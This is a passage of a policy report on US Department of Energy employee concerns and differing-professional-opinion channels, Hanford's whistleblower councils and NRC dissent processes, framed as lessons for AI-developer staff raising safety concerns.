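# Employee Concerns and Differing Professional Opinions at the US Department of Energy, and What They Teach About Channels for AI-Risk Dissent

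## What the two channels are for

The US Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons plants, its national laboratories and the cleanup of the sites that produced plutonium and uranium during the Cold War. When people who work at these places think something is unsafe or badly managed, they can raise it through two internal channels, even if their managers disagree. The Employee Concerns Program (ECP) accepts nearly any concern about how DOE and its contractors do their work. The Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) process covers only technical disagreements about environment, safety or health. An employee submits a signed, written disagreement, a panel reviews it, and a senior official responds with written reasons.

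Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face a version of the same problem. Their staff are often the first to see a hazard, and their employer largely decides whether it matters. DOE has had decades to learn what goes right and wrong in that arrangement.

### Who owns, who operates, who regulates

DOE owns its main sites and hires contractors to run them. When it revised its whistleblower rule for contractor staff, the Department of Energy (2019) noted that contractors run most of its facilities and that their employees far outnumber its own. *The Department of Energy's Oversight of the Employee Concerns Program* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2023) reports that contractors operate 16 of the 17 national laboratories. The operator, known as a management and operating contractor, can be a company or a university body, such as the University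 of California, which runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. So a worried engineer at a DOE site usually works for a contractor, on a contract that DOE pays for and supervises.

DOE governs this system through written orders. An order binds federal staff directly, but it binds a contractor only once DOE has put the order's attachment, the Contractor Requirements Document, into the contract. At the laboratory NLR, for example, the parties changed the contract to replace the employee concerns requirements of 2001 with those of 2019. Until DOE makes such a change, the contractor stays under the old rules, as ExchangeMonitor's *DOE Retools Employee Concerns Program* (2019) reported when the newer order appeared. Two sites can therefore be under different editions of the program at the same time.

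DOE also largely regulates its own nuclear safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors, has no authority over most DOE sites, so the department writes the rules, checks compliance and grants exceptions. In 2005, for example, DOE proposed a minimum set of safety and health requirements for its contractors, with exemptions available. The department's safety office would have had a significant part in the exemption process, but approval would have rested with the senior official who had line management responsibility, meaning responsibility for getting the work done, and whose program stood to gain from the exemption.

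The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent federal board, monitors the weapons sites from outside DOE. It advises DOE but cannot order it to do anything. DOE consulted the Board on the rule just described to resolve objections the Board had raised. The Board's position in 2026 looks weak. According to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026), its chair told Congress in a letter that summer that the Board could not get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases. A nuclear-news blog post, *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), said the Board had only one of its five members, too few for the quorum it needs to issue formal recommendations. Both accounts call for some caution, because the letter gives one party's side of a dispute and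 the post urges readers to lobby their representatives. But an adviser with less access has to rely more on what insiders are willing to report.

### One ventilation calculation, three questions

Suppose an engineer works for a contractor at a waste treatment plant. She thinks a ventilation calculation is wrong because the fans it specifies would move too little air to stop a flammable gas from building up. Which channel she should use depends on the question she wants answered.

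If she wants somebody to look into it, she has an employee concern. *Department of Energy Order 442.1B, Department of Energy Employee Concerns Program*, Deputy Secretary Brouillette's 2019 announcement of the current ECP order, defines a concern as a good faith expression that some activity, policy or practice of DOE or its contractors "should be improved, modified, or terminated." She doesn't have to prove her point. DOE encourages her to try her supervisor first but lets her go straight to an ECP office. The program's web page, *DOE Employee Concerns Program*, invites people who want to stay anonymous to pick a code name.

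The ECP manager who receives the concern can investigate it or hand it to someone else. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Employee Concerns Program Description* (2019) distinguishes two ways of handing it over. In a referral, another office investigates and reports back, and the ECP manager must check that the response addresses the concern. In a transfer, the other office takes over, and the ECP manager has no further duty to the employee. The difference matters to our engineer because if her concern had been transferred to the group that approved the fans, that group would be answering her.

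Now suppose managers have already looked at the calculation and stand by it. She has read their reasons and still thinks they are wrong. This is a technical disagreement, and the DPO process exists for it. The Department of Energy, in *Differing Professional Opinions for Technical Issues* (2011), sets three conditions:

1. The opinion differs from a management decision, a stated position or an established policy or practice.
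2. In the employee's own view, nobody has adequately considered it.
3. Left unaddressed, the issue has a reasonable probability of significant harm to environment, safety or health.

The second condition is easy to meet, since it depends on what the employee thinks. The third is harder, because she has to explain what could happen and, if possible, give the technical basis. DOE gives two examples to show where the boundary falls. A worker whose bad back keeps him from a task has a health problem but no technical issue, so his case belongs with personnel. A concern would qualify if it involved an operation in which chemicals could react and release chlorine, and which the safety analysis has not properly covered. The concern about the fans would also qualify.

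The third question arises if, a month later, her manager takes her off the project and she believes the calculation is the reason. She now has a retaliation complaint. The body that hears it decides whether her employer punished her for speaking up and, if so, what she is owed, but a ruling in her favor would not change the fans. Under one of the statutes in the Department of Energy's *Reporting Worker Safety and Health Concerns*, an undated table of available routes, it is enough that a contractor employee reasonably believed she was disclosing, for example, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She could therefore win even if she was wrong about the airflow, and if the manager had some other reason to move her, she could lose even if she was right.

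Deciding a concern is different from remedying retaliation, though people easily confuse the two. Retaliation cases run more like lawsuits. Under DOE's procedure for contractor staff, as set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), each side can use depositions, property inspections and document requests to learn about the other's evidence before a hearing. DOE created this procedure because the Whistleblower Protection Act covers only federal employees, which leaves out most of the people at DOE sites.

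The ECP partly overlaps with the process for reprisal complaints. Brouillette's definition of a concern also includes a claim that the employee has suffered harassment or reprisal for raising an earlier one, and an ECP office can receive a formal complaint. The Federal Register (2019) mentions a 2016 decision about such a complaint, in which DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals, which rules on them, required the ECP to show the complainant the employer's response and allow a reply. The same ECP office may therefore hear that a calculation is wrong and that somebody suffered for questioning it. It can look into the calculation, but the legal remedy for the reprisal comes from elsewhere.

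Employees have to work out for themselves which channel to use. The staff notice from UCOR, a cleanup contractor at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, is fairly helpful because it gives separate contacts for UCOR's own ECP, for retaliation complaints and for the DOE official who receives DPOs. DOE's table of routes lists eight programs but omits the DPO process.

### The channels side by side

The comparison below is based on the DPO order, Berkeley's manual and two Department of Energy documents: *Employee Concerns and Differing Professional Opinion* (2024), a notice from the Deputy Secretary to all staff, and *A simplified overview of the Employee Concerns Program (ECP) process*.

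| | Employee Concerns Program | Differing Professional Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Current federal, contractor and subcontractor employees | The same groups, for work on DOE projects; naval reactor work and the Bonneville Power Administration fall outside |
| Subjects | Nearly anything, including safety, security, quality and management, plus reprisal for an earlier concern | Technical issues of environment, safety or health that routine processes have failed to settle |
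| Anonymous or confidential filing | Both possible; confidentiality has limits | Neither |
| Who decides | The ECP manager makes a finding and management chooses the fix; after a transfer, the receiving office answers | The Final Decision Manager, a senior DOE official, after a panel's report |
| Appeal | None in DOE's outline of the process | To the responsible Under Secretary |

The row on anonymity probably matters most to a frightened employee. DOE allows an ECP office to pass a technical concern on to the DPO process. But DPO managers do not accept anonymous or confidential submissions, so an engineer who hides her name cannot have a DPO panel review her calculation. The practical case for the rule is that the panel is supposed to talk to the submitter when it needs something clarified, which is hard to do without knowing who she is.

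The engineer may give up little protection by signing a differing professional opinion (DPO). Berkeley's manual warns that colleagues may recognize who raised a confidential concern if she has already voiced it to a supervisor or if the concern is unusual enough. Both are likely for a specialist, because she must try routine routes such as talking to her managers before using the DPO process, and perhaps only a few people on site could have found the error. Confidentiality probably protects a technician who reports that a crew skips its checks more than it protects the one engineer who understands the fans.

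The two channels also differ in who decides. A contractor runs its own ECP, so an employee who raises a concern may get her finding from another employee of the same contractor. A DPO goes to DOE, and a DOE employee must chair the panel. The contractor's duties are to tell its staff about the process, give them time to use it, protect them, and help when DOE asks.

The ECP has no appeal step, which hurts some users more than others. The Deputy Secretary's 2024 notice counts the ECP among the routine processes that an employee may exhaust before filing a DPO, so someone with a technical safety concern can use the DPO process as something close to an appeal. An employee who thinks the maintenance budget is being mismanaged has no equivalent option.

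### Places outside both channels

Several other bodies may become involved in a case, each with a different role. DOE's Inspector General investigates fraud, waste and abuse, and a DPO manager who receives such an allegation must send it there. The DNFSB can take up a safety question at a defense nuclear facility and advise the Secretary of Energy on it. Congress can question officials, hold hearings and change DOE's budget or the law. DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals, the Inspector General and the Department of Labor handle complaints of retaliation against the employee under different laws. The Office of Enterprise Assessments, which is inside DOE but separate from line management, is responsible for evaluating how well the ECP works overall, but does not decide individual concerns.

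### Independence and effectiveness

A channel can have a fine written procedure and still be useless, so it helps to ask two things of it.

The first is independence, which depends on who appoints and pays the person who decides, and who can overrule the decision. Both DOE channels sit inside the department or its contractors, so neither can be fully independent. The distance between the person who decides and the manager whose decision is in dispute varies, and for the ECP it can be short. Officials in DOE's health and safety office told the DOE Office of Inspector General that the heads of DOE's organizational units and the managers of its field offices designate the department's ECP managers and provide their resources. Those heads and field office managers also have programs to deliver. At Berkeley, the ECP manager operates independently of line management and can go directly to the laboratory's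 director, which helps, though the laboratory still employs everyone involved.

The DPO process moves the decision further from the management being challenged, but the lines of authority still meet higher up. An Under Secretary assigns the DPO managers, picks the Final Decision Manager for each case, must agree to any departure from the panel's recommendation, and rules on any appeal. The requirement that the Final Decision Manager be above or apart from the manager who made the contested decision applies only "where practicable." Screening can also happen close to the work. In December 2025, the Department of Energy's DPO page directed disagreements about any Office of Nuclear Energy facility to the manager of its Idaho Operations Office, a field office of the kind that oversees contractors. DOE provides for substitutes when a DPO manager has a real or perceived conflict of interest, but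 someone must first notice the conflict and act on it.

The second test is effectiveness, which covers whether people use the channel, whether it changes decisions, how fast it works, and whether its users come to harm. No single number is enough to judge any of these. Few filings may mean that supervisors settle problems early, or that the work environment is chilled, with people keeping quiet because they expect punishment or expect nothing to happen. If a panel rejects most submissions, it may be deferring to management or the submitters may mostly be wrong, and the only way to tell is to check the technical record of each case. Speed is easier to judge, because a correct answer about the fans is worth much less once the plant is built around them. Harm to users is partly a matter for the retaliation procedures, but it also counts here because if the engineer loses her project after filing,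 her colleagues will notice, even if the panel agreed with her.

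## The first employee concerns offices and the Hanford councils, to 2005

Hanford, a 586-square-mile site in Washington State, made plutonium for US nuclear weapons from 1944 until 1988. For most of that time, its managers tried to stop workers from learning more than their own jobs required. *When the Whistle Didn't Blow* (Day, 2014) describes wartime construction crews who were cleared for only one side of a reactor, while a single person could see the whole blueprint. One construction worker recalled that a colleague asked about the object he was working on and was told he would be out if he asked again. Need-to-know rules continued through the Cold War, so few people could notice a hazard outside their own area.

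In 1986 DOE released 19,000 pages of Hanford documents, including memos whose writers had wanted to warn the public about radioactive releases. No warning went out. The largest one-day release came in December 1949, when the site deliberately sent nearly 8,000 curies of iodine-131 up its stacks in an experiment meant to help estimate Soviet weapons production. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 released 15 curies. By Day's account, the pressure to disclose all this came from the public, the press and politicians, not from people who worked at the site.

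*Healing Hanford* (Government Executive, 1999) reports that from 1988 the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group that represents whistleblowers, helped Hanford workers file dozens of complaints against their employers. Each case cost from $500,000 to millions of dollars to litigate. Tom Carpenter, the group's director, said that investigations before 1994 often led to further reprisals, such as orders to undergo a psychiatric evaluation. Carpenter represented one side, but John Wagoner, who had managed the site for DOE for more than eight years, spoke of "a bad history" too. Carpenter also said that even when his clients won, the safety issue got lost in arguments over who said what to whom, a problem that bears more directly on the ECP.

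In a 1995 study for DOE, the National Academy of Public Administration estimated that more than 100 such cases remained unresolved by 1994, many of them after more than a decade. Hazel O'Leary, then Energy Secretary, later recalled that DOE already had a structure for dealing with them. The people running it admitted to her that they lacked the power and the staff, and they believed that others doubted the department's commitment. O'Leary wanted a system that would review old and new allegations and reduce hostility between whistleblowers and the department.

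### From the 1993 directive to the 1999 order

DOE had issued a directive, DOE 5480.29, *Employee Concerns Management System*, on January 15, 1993, five days before the Clinton administration took office. The directive therefore predated O'Leary's tenure, and it may have been part of the structure she found wanting. Order 442.1 replaced it on February 1, 1999 (Department of Energy, 1999). DOE reissued the order as 442.1A on June 6, 2001, a change the Department of Energy (2001) described as administrative. The new version reflected the creation of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency within DOE that Congress had set up to run the weapons programs. It remained in force until the new order of 2019.

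DOE required little of its contractors in the 2001 order. They had to help DOE resolve concerns, tell their staff about the right to report them, and cooperate with checks on whether they had fixed a valid problem. The order did not require them to run their own concerns offices. DOE's ECP managers had to find out from contracting officers whether a given contract required one.

A guide that the Department of Energy (1999) published with the original order shows how an office was meant to work. If the engineer with doubts about the fans had gone to one in 1999, staff would have taken her name, job and contact details, and asked what she had already tried and whether she wanted confidentiality. They would have written the concern down, preferably with her signature. If she held back a detail, they would have asked why, without demanding so much information that she gave up.

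Next they would have ranked the hazard. An imminent danger, one that could kill or seriously injure somebody before normal procedures could remove it, called for an investigation within 24 hours. A serious condition, with a substantial probability of death, serious injury, or damage to property or the environment, called for one within 3 working days. Anything less serious could wait up to 20. Gas already collecting in a running plant would probably belong in the top rank. An error in an unbuilt plant is harder to place, because it endangers no one for years.

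The office could then either investigate the calculation, usually with access to sites, records and witnesses, or refer it to another office and ask for a report within 30 days. The group run by the engineer's supervisor could investigate only if the engineer agreed. DOE also told offices to avoid investigators with a conflict of interest, but the rest of the engineer's company could still be asked to investigate.

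The office could close the case before anyone fixed the fans, once an investigation had identified the necessary correction and the responsible office had agreed to make it. It could also close a concern by transferring it, or by judging it frivolous or too general to investigate. The number of closed cases is therefore a poor measure of how many hazards were eliminated. If the engineer was still dissatisfied, the 2001 order entitled her to be told whether another office had authority over the subject.

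DOE did mention a more ambitious option in the guide, which was for an office to convene a review panel of employees, managers, outside experts or other interested parties to examine a concern and recommend a resolution. Hanford had used a mixed panel of this kind since the mid-1990s.

### The Hanford Joint Council

In 1992 Christine Gregoire, then head of Washington State's Department of Ecology, asked the University of Washington to study how Hanford handled whistleblowers. The study team recommended a new, independent way to resolve their disputes. Westinghouse Hanford, the main contractor, signed an agreement with public interest groups in 1994, DOE approved it, and the Hanford Joint Council was operating by the end of 1995. Brock (2013), *Filling in the Holes in Whistleblower Protection Systems*, gives the fullest account of what followed the study, though he is hardly a detached witness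 because he served on the study team and then became the council's founding chair.

In 1999 the council had seven seats, Government Executive reported. Carpenter and another public interest representative held two, contractor managers held two, community leaders from outside the site held two, and a former whistleblower who had become a whistleblowers' attorney held one. DOE gave the council a grant to secure its independence but took no seat, because the council was meant to solve problems at the contractor level.

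In a typical case, by the time the council became involved, an employee had alleged safety violations, two levels of supervisors had dismissed the allegations, and he was about to lose his job for insubordination. The council looked at the safety issue and the job together, which neither an engineering review nor a personnel office would normally do. It also worked on hazards that affected more than one person. The University of Washington, in an account of the council's closing report, mentions the council's efforts to protect workers from beryllium, a toxic metal, and to get workers independent medical tests after an explosion in 1997.

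Nearly 100 employees contacted the council over its eight years. It formally took 40 cases and reported resolving all of them, at an average cost of $62,000 each. Its budget averaged $360,000 a year.

Government Executive described the council's recommendations as not binding, while according to the University of Washington the participating companies had agreed to implement any recommendation that had the council's consensus. The companies had probably made a promise that nobody could enforce. Wagoner said that a company rejected a recommendation "at some peril," given the range of people who had agreed on it. He also acknowledged that management's lawyers sometimes resisted because they thought the company could get off more lightly in court. When a company president wanted to accept anyway, Wagoner backed the president.

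The promise lasted only as long as the companies wanted it to. Six chief executives served while the council existed, and each change slowed its work. Some middle managers breached employees' confidentiality. In March 2003 Fluor Hanford, which had replaced Westinghouse as the main contractor, told the council that it was leaving and would put its money into internal safety efforts instead. The council closed that year. The University of Washington attributes the closure to a loss of corporate funding, but in 1999 the money had come from a DOE grant that had just been extended for five years. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since DOE pays for its contractors' work, but the contractor's decision ended the council.

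### The Hanford Concerns Council

Brock wrote that the system had operated for sixteen of the previous eighteen years, so the gap was short. He also wrote that companies, advocates and neutral members had revised its charter in 2004 and 2005 with DOE's cooperation, which suggests that it returned, as the Hanford Concerns Council, in about 2005. By his account, companies take part because they would otherwise face depositions, legal fees and months of disrupted work.

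The new council was larger and its rules were more explicit. Three members from the company concerned, three from employee advocacy groups, three neutrals with no ties to Hanford and a neutral chair took part in each case. Anyone already involved in the dispute had to stay out. A case went roughly like this:

1. At intake, the council decided whether it had jurisdiction and could help. It left the merits for later.
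2. The employee, the company and the council signed an agreement to keep the matter confidential and put other proceedings on hold. The employee could leave at any time and go back to them.
3. The council calmed the situation, for example by moving the employee temporarily or holding off a pending dismissal.
4. A subcommittee with at least one company member, one advocate and one neutral interviewed people and read the documents. If it needed a technical expert, all sides had to agree on the choice.
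5. The full council sought consensus and took its recommendation to the employee and the company's president.

Under the 2008 charter, the company was expected to carry out any consensus recommendation, with narrow exceptions, but the employee could refuse. According to Brock, no company or employee had rejected a recommendation by 2013.

This commitment is weaker than it sounds. Consensus included the company's own three members, so a company had promised to do only what its senior managers on the council had already accepted. The same rule protected the employee, since the advocates could block a bad deal. The rule may also explain why presidents said yes so reliably, since people they trusted had seen the evidence and agreed.

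Brock puts the total at about 140 cases received, with roughly half accepted and all of those resolved. If the earlier figures count cases the same way, the second council had received some 40 cases by then and accepted about 30. The perfect record deserves some suspicion because the council chose its cases and counted one as resolved when both parties accepted the recommendation. The figure therefore measures agreement and doesn't show whether the employee was right about the hazard. Confidentiality also keeps outsiders from checking. Brock concedes that a few relationships deteriorated again afterwards, often when the company's ownership or responsibilities changed.

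One of the council's technical efforts is public. In 2010 an independent panel working through the council reviewed how the contractor at Hanford's waste tanks protected workers from chemical vapors, and the contractor adopted most of the panel's recommendations. The council thus changed a practice that affected many people, which a settlement over one person's job would not have done.

The Government Accountability Project's undated press release, *‘Hanford Challenge’ a GAP Sponsored Project*, announced that Carpenter's new organization would stay in the council and try to bring in more contractors. Brock still chaired the council in 2014, when Day thanked him in her acknowledgements. It is unclear whether the council still takes cases in 2026.

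### What an outside neutral added

Hanford's ordinary concerns offices also claim to be neutral. The Hanford Site's *Hanford ECP Brochure* (2025) describes their role as acting as a "neutral third party." But an ECP investigator works for DOE or the contractor, so a frightened employee has to take the claim on trust. At the council, an advocate who had spent years opposing the company could tell her that a proposed resolution was fair. The council could also delay a dismissal while it worked, a power that DOE's 1999 guide does not give an ECP office. And it went directly to the company's president, which mattered because, according to the Joint Council's closing report, top officials were often more responsive to safety concerns than some middle managers.

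In 1999 Susan Brechbill, chief counsel at DOE's Hanford office, told Government Executive that the council handled few cases and involved more people than necessary, and that Brock alone, hired as a mediator, "might do as well, and be cheaper." She also expected the council to be eclipsed by other channels that had opened by then, including ECP hotlines and a small DPO program for the office's federal staff. Brock answered that the council had first planned to hand cases to mediators but quickly found that this would not resolve them, because capable people had usually tried mediation already and failed.

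She was right about the numbers, as the two councils together accepted only four or five cases a year. Brock's answer seems better for the worst disputes, though nobody ran a proper comparison. The newer channels did not resolve the question of trust either. During the dispute over Hanford's Waste Treatment Plant, the Hanford Advisory Board's *HAB Consensus Advice # 255* (2012) urged DOE's concerns offices at the site to investigate allegations of reprisal rigorously and ensure that employees got redress.

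The councils could help only people whose employers had joined. Five pipe fitters at a Fluor subcontractor said that they had lost their jobs for raising safety concerns, but their case never reached the Joint Council, partly because the main contract was passing to a new contractor at the time. Even participating companies needed a reason to stay. Brock disliked litigation, but he thought that employers would probably not take part at all without enforceable rights and the threat of a lawsuit.

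## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's model and DOE's version of 2006

The Hanford councils handled disputes that already threatened somebody's job. For technical disagreements that had not gone that far, DOE borrowed a model from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC (2014) reported making hundreds, if not thousands, of decisions a year. An NRC engineer who disputes one is usually arguing with colleagues about another organization's plant, whereas a DOE dissenter is often challenging the people who are building or running the plant.

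The NRC had a formal process by 1990, the year of the special panel that led to NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (1992). The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* examined the process again in September 2000. In March 2001 the executive director for operations, who heads the agency's staff, set up another panel of a chair from the investigations office, four senior managers and one union representative, according to the NRC. These two reviews led to the directive that the NRC (2004) issued in May 2004, which was in force when DOE wrote its own rules. The NRC added a separate process for objecting to drafts, called non-concurrence, in about 2006.

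### From a draft letter to an appeal

Suppose an NRC engineer is reviewing a draft letter that accepts a plant's ventilation calculation, and she thinks the fans are too weak. The NRC expects her to talk to her supervisor or the managers responsible for the letter. These talks have no deadline, and nobody has to keep a record of them.

If talking fails while the letter is still a draft, she can file a non-concurrence, a formal objection to the document. Managers are supposed to evaluate the objection before they sign. They can sign earlier if they have a "compelling reason," according to *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review (Harrison, 2018).

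Once the letter goes out, it is an established position, and she can challenge it with a DPO even if she has already lost the same argument as a non-concurrence. The subject need not be technical. The latest edition of the directive, from the NRC (2023), covers legal and policy positions too, and even administrative ones, if they relate to the agency's mission. A colleague who thinks that the letter misreads a regulation could therefore file as well. A DPO then goes through these steps:

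1. The engineer describes the agency's position, her own view, the consequences of ignoring it and some alternatives. She rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, and she can suggest panel members. If she wants confidentiality, a manager can file for her and relay messages.
2. The program manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement decide whether the filing qualifies, with a goal of 10 business days. The program manager may also bring her together with the official who would decide the case. If they agree on a solution, she can withdraw the DPO.
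3. Otherwise a panel of specialists who are independent of the issue reviews it and reports to an office director, a regional administrator or one of their deputies. That official decides and explains why.
4. She can appeal to the executive director, or to the commissioners if the office concerned reports to them. Contractor staff can file a DPO but cannot appeal.

The NRC aims to decide a case within 135 business days, or about six months, and to settle an appeal within another 77. In 2004 the goals were 60 calendar days for a routine case and 120 for a complex one. The older directive also gave the submitter a more definite say over the panel. Managers chose the chair and a technical expert, and the chair picked a third member from three names the submitter supplied. Under the 2023 directive, the submitter helps set up the panel, along with the program manager, the enforcement director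 and the official who will decide the case.

### Three closed cases

The NRC considers publishing a closed case if the submitter asks, and it can withhold parts of the file. The public record therefore overrepresents submitters who wanted their dispute known.

One published file concerns Generic Safety Issue 191, the question of whether debris from a broken pipe could clog the screens that feed a reactor's emergency cooling pumps. An employee objected to the process NRC staff planned to use to close the issue. In *Ad Hoc Review Panel*, Leeds (2008) appointed three people on November 4 to examine the objection. The employee later appealed. Leeds wrote a statement of his views for the appeal on July 9, 2009, and the program manager wrote to the executive director about the case on July 15. The NRC (2010) released the file the following June.

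More than eight months passed between the panel's appointment and the appeal reaching the executive director. The 2004 directive allowed 120 days for a complex case, unless the executive director or the commissioners extended the deadline, and 21 days to appeal. Leeds also ran the office that regulates reactors, so he was probably judging his own staff's work. The panel made the review somewhat more independent of him, and the appeal went to his superior.

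A slow review of a dissent matters more when the disputed decision is temporary. At the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, one of Unit 3's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test run. These generators power safety equipment when the outside supply fails. The license let the reactor run for up to 10 days with one out of service, and the owner asked for 21 days and then for 62. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, reports that NRC staff filed DPOs against the agency's approval. He was writing on the blog of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC. His subtitle, "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong," suggests he thought the dissenters won many points but lost the case.

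Whoever was right, an ordinary DPO was poorly suited to that dispute. It could start only after the approval, and even a review that met the 60-day goal of 2004 would have taken nearly all of the 62 days the approval covered. Managers can act immediately on a filing if they agree that it appears urgent for public safety. A non-concurrence could at least have reached them before they signed.

NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) shows in more detail how a panel reasons. The submitter thought that an inspection report on this Washington State reactor was inadequate. The panel divided the complaint into numbered points and ruled on each separately. On one point, the panel wrote that further description would help readers, but it still found the point unsubstantiated. On another, the submitter argued that the inspection report had accepted the plant's review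 of past operating experience even though the report's own details supported the opposite conclusion. The panel set out each claim beside its answer, so an outsider can dispute the rulings.

### How often staff use the process, and what happens to them

Few people file, and the NRC's chart of non-concurrences for 2007 to 2019 has a scale that stops at 25 a year. The share of DPOs that succeed is unclear. The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep both processes even if they never changed a decision, because the agency valued giving staff a formal way to be heard and answered. That purpose is respectable, but a process could fully achieve it without ever correcting a mistake.

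NRC staff have become less afraid to speak. In a 1994 survey, 25% of respondents thought the climate for using the DPO process was favorable and 40% did not. Some called filing "suicidal to your career." The share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, though most of the increase came before 2009. These figures come from the agency's Office of Enforcement's study of reprisal, a redacted version of which appears in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

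Some employees still worried about using the formal processes. In the 2015 survey, about a third of employees thought that non-concurrences and DPOs harmed careers, and about half did not know. About 62% said they would be willing to use one of these processes. About 15% said they would not, and 82% of them gave fear of negative consequences as the reason.

People who had filed dissents reported worse experiences. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) says that 75% of respondents in a survey of non-concurrence filers reported poor performance reviews afterwards. The Dissenter's *US Government Employees View Dissent Channels As Risky* says that every respondent in another NRC survey reported some negative consequence. The groups were so small that the NRC deleted the percentages from its study to protect people's identities,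 and those who felt mistreated may have been more likely to respond. The surveys also recorded what people believed had happened to them. In 2010, however, the NRC's Inspector General confirmed several cases in which a filer's rating fell in the period right after a non-concurrence, but could not establish that the filing was the cause.

The study found that the data did not conclusively show pervasive reprisal or a chilled work environment. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, drew the opposite conclusion. He pointed out that Renee Pedersen, who wrote the study, had managed the DPO and non-concurrence programs for many years. Pedersen's argument in the study is probably more useful, that for this purpose a belief in reprisal does as much damage as actual reprisal.

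Even so, the NRC compares well with other federal agencies. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach (2020), in *Stifling Dissent*, examined federal dissent channels for the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Unlike the State Department, the NRC publishes how often staff use its channel, what they dispute and how the disputes end. POGO's *New Report Finds Policy Dissent Channels for Federal Workers Fall Short* says that many of the group's recommendations are based on NRC practice.

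Harrison's 2018 review collected more than 400 concerns about the two processes. Submitters mostly doubted that the processes worked, while the managers who decided cases mostly thought the processes took too much effort. He recommended, among other things, letting managers decide some cases without a panel, for example when an issue repeated an old one. But he expected the greatest benefit from someone skilled at resolving conflict, such as an ombudsman.

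The 2023 directive adopted several of his ideas for saving time. It introduced the early attempt at settlement, allowed deputies to act as decision-makers, and added a "Tiger Team" of experts to support the process. Its list of changes does not mention an ombudsman. The faster process may help submitters too, since a quick meeting with the right manager can be better than a six-month review. But the managers' complaint seems to have had more influence than the submitters'.

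Pressure to economize continued in 2025. One of the main subjects of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) was DPOs and concurrence. The Alliance wanted the NRC to hear differing views "without consuming disproportionate resources." It is unclear whether the NRC had changed the process in response by October 2026.

### What DOE copied and what it left out

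DOE issued its own rules on November 16, 2006. Policy 442.1, *Differing Professional Opinions on Technical Issues Related to Environment, Safety, and Health* (2006), stated the principle. A companion text, the *Differing Professional Opinions Manual* (2006), numbered 442.1-1, set out the steps. Both remained in force until the 2011 order replaced them.

It is unclear what prompted the two DOE texts. The policy presents the process as a supplement to the ECP and names no accident or audit as a cause. It doesn't cite the DNFSB's recommendations on oversight either, so any link to the Board remains unproven. DOE already had some local DPO processes. Both texts mention them, and the Hanford office had one.

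DOE's 2006 version clearly borrowed from the NRC's model. Both agencies promised a workplace that "encourages employees to make known their best professional judgments," and both followed that promise with almost the same list of subjects on which employees might disagree. DOE also adopted much of the NRC's filing form, its ban on appointing the submitter's superiors to the panel, and its rule that a panel must stick to the issue as the submitter first wrote it.

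| | NRC directive, 2004 | DOE manual, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Technical, legal and policy issues | Technical issues of environment, safety and health |
| Who may file | NRC employees | Federal, contractor and subcontractor employees |
| Confidential filing | Yes, through a manager | No; such concerns go to the ECP |
| Panel | Normally three, one from the submitter's list | As few as one; DOE must only consider the submitter's names |
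| Departing from the panel's advice | The office director decides and gives reasons | A more senior official must agree |
| Closed cases | Public release possible if the submitter asks | DOE keeps the file for at least 75 years, with no step for releasing it |

The limit on subjects probably hurt dissenters most. The engineer at the waste treatment plant could challenge the airflow calculation. But if she believed nobody had rechecked it because the contractor would earn a fee for finishing early, she would probably have had to leave out the fee, since DOE excluded contract matters unless they related directly to a technical safety issue. The DPO manager was supposed to help her narrow a mixed complaint to the part that qualified. DOE did not explain the limit. It keeps panels on questions that specialists can answer, but it also keeps them from considering the policy that may have produced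 a hazard.

DOE's refusal of confidential filings looks harder to justify beside the NRC's rules. At the NRC, a manager can file on a submitter's behalf and relay the panel's questions and the submitter's answers. The NRC warns that this may not protect the submitter's identity, but it still gives an engineer who is afraid of being identified more protection than DOE did.

In other respects DOE improved on its model. It opened the process to contractor staff and let them appeal. A dissatisfied submitter could ask to meet the Final Decision Manager before appealing. Under the manual, senior officials had to stop or curtail work where necessary until they had resolved the issue, and the sample form included a question about whether the danger was imminent. The schedule was fairly quick, at about twelve weeks from filing to decision without extensions.

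However, a line manager with the authority to act had to agree to any action the decision required. If DOE's managers chose to do something else, or nothing, the DPO manager recorded that. Even if the engineer persuaded the panel and the Final Decision Manager that the fans were too weak, line management still had to agree to replace them.

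## The Differing Professional Opinion order, 2011 to 2026

On July 29, 2011, the Department of Energy replaced its 2006 documents on differing professional opinions with a single order, 442.2. The department changed some pages in October 2016 and otherwise kept the same process for fifteen years. In August 2026 it took the order out of at least one laboratory's contract and listed it there as cancelled.

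### Getting a disagreement accepted

An opinion had to meet three conditions to count as a DPO. One of them, a reasonable probability of significant harm, fits badly with nuclear safety, where people mostly worry about unlikely accidents. Suppose the weak fans at the waste treatment plant gave it a 1 in 10,000 chance of a gas explosion in any year. Over 40 years of operation, that comes to about 0.4%, or 1 in 250. A literal-minded official could decide that 0.4% was not a reasonable probability, even though the explosion might kill people. Elsewhere in the order, DOE required the official who screened a filing to verify only that it involved technical issues that "could impact" environment, safety or health. This lower standard makes more sense for rare disasters, but DOE left both in the text.

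The engineer also had to try the ordinary routes first, such as talking to her managers, commenting during document reviews, or going to a local concerns office. DOE set no minimum number of attempts and no waiting period. It allowed for cases where these routes could not deal with a concern effectively, so a manager probably could not block a DPO by never answering.

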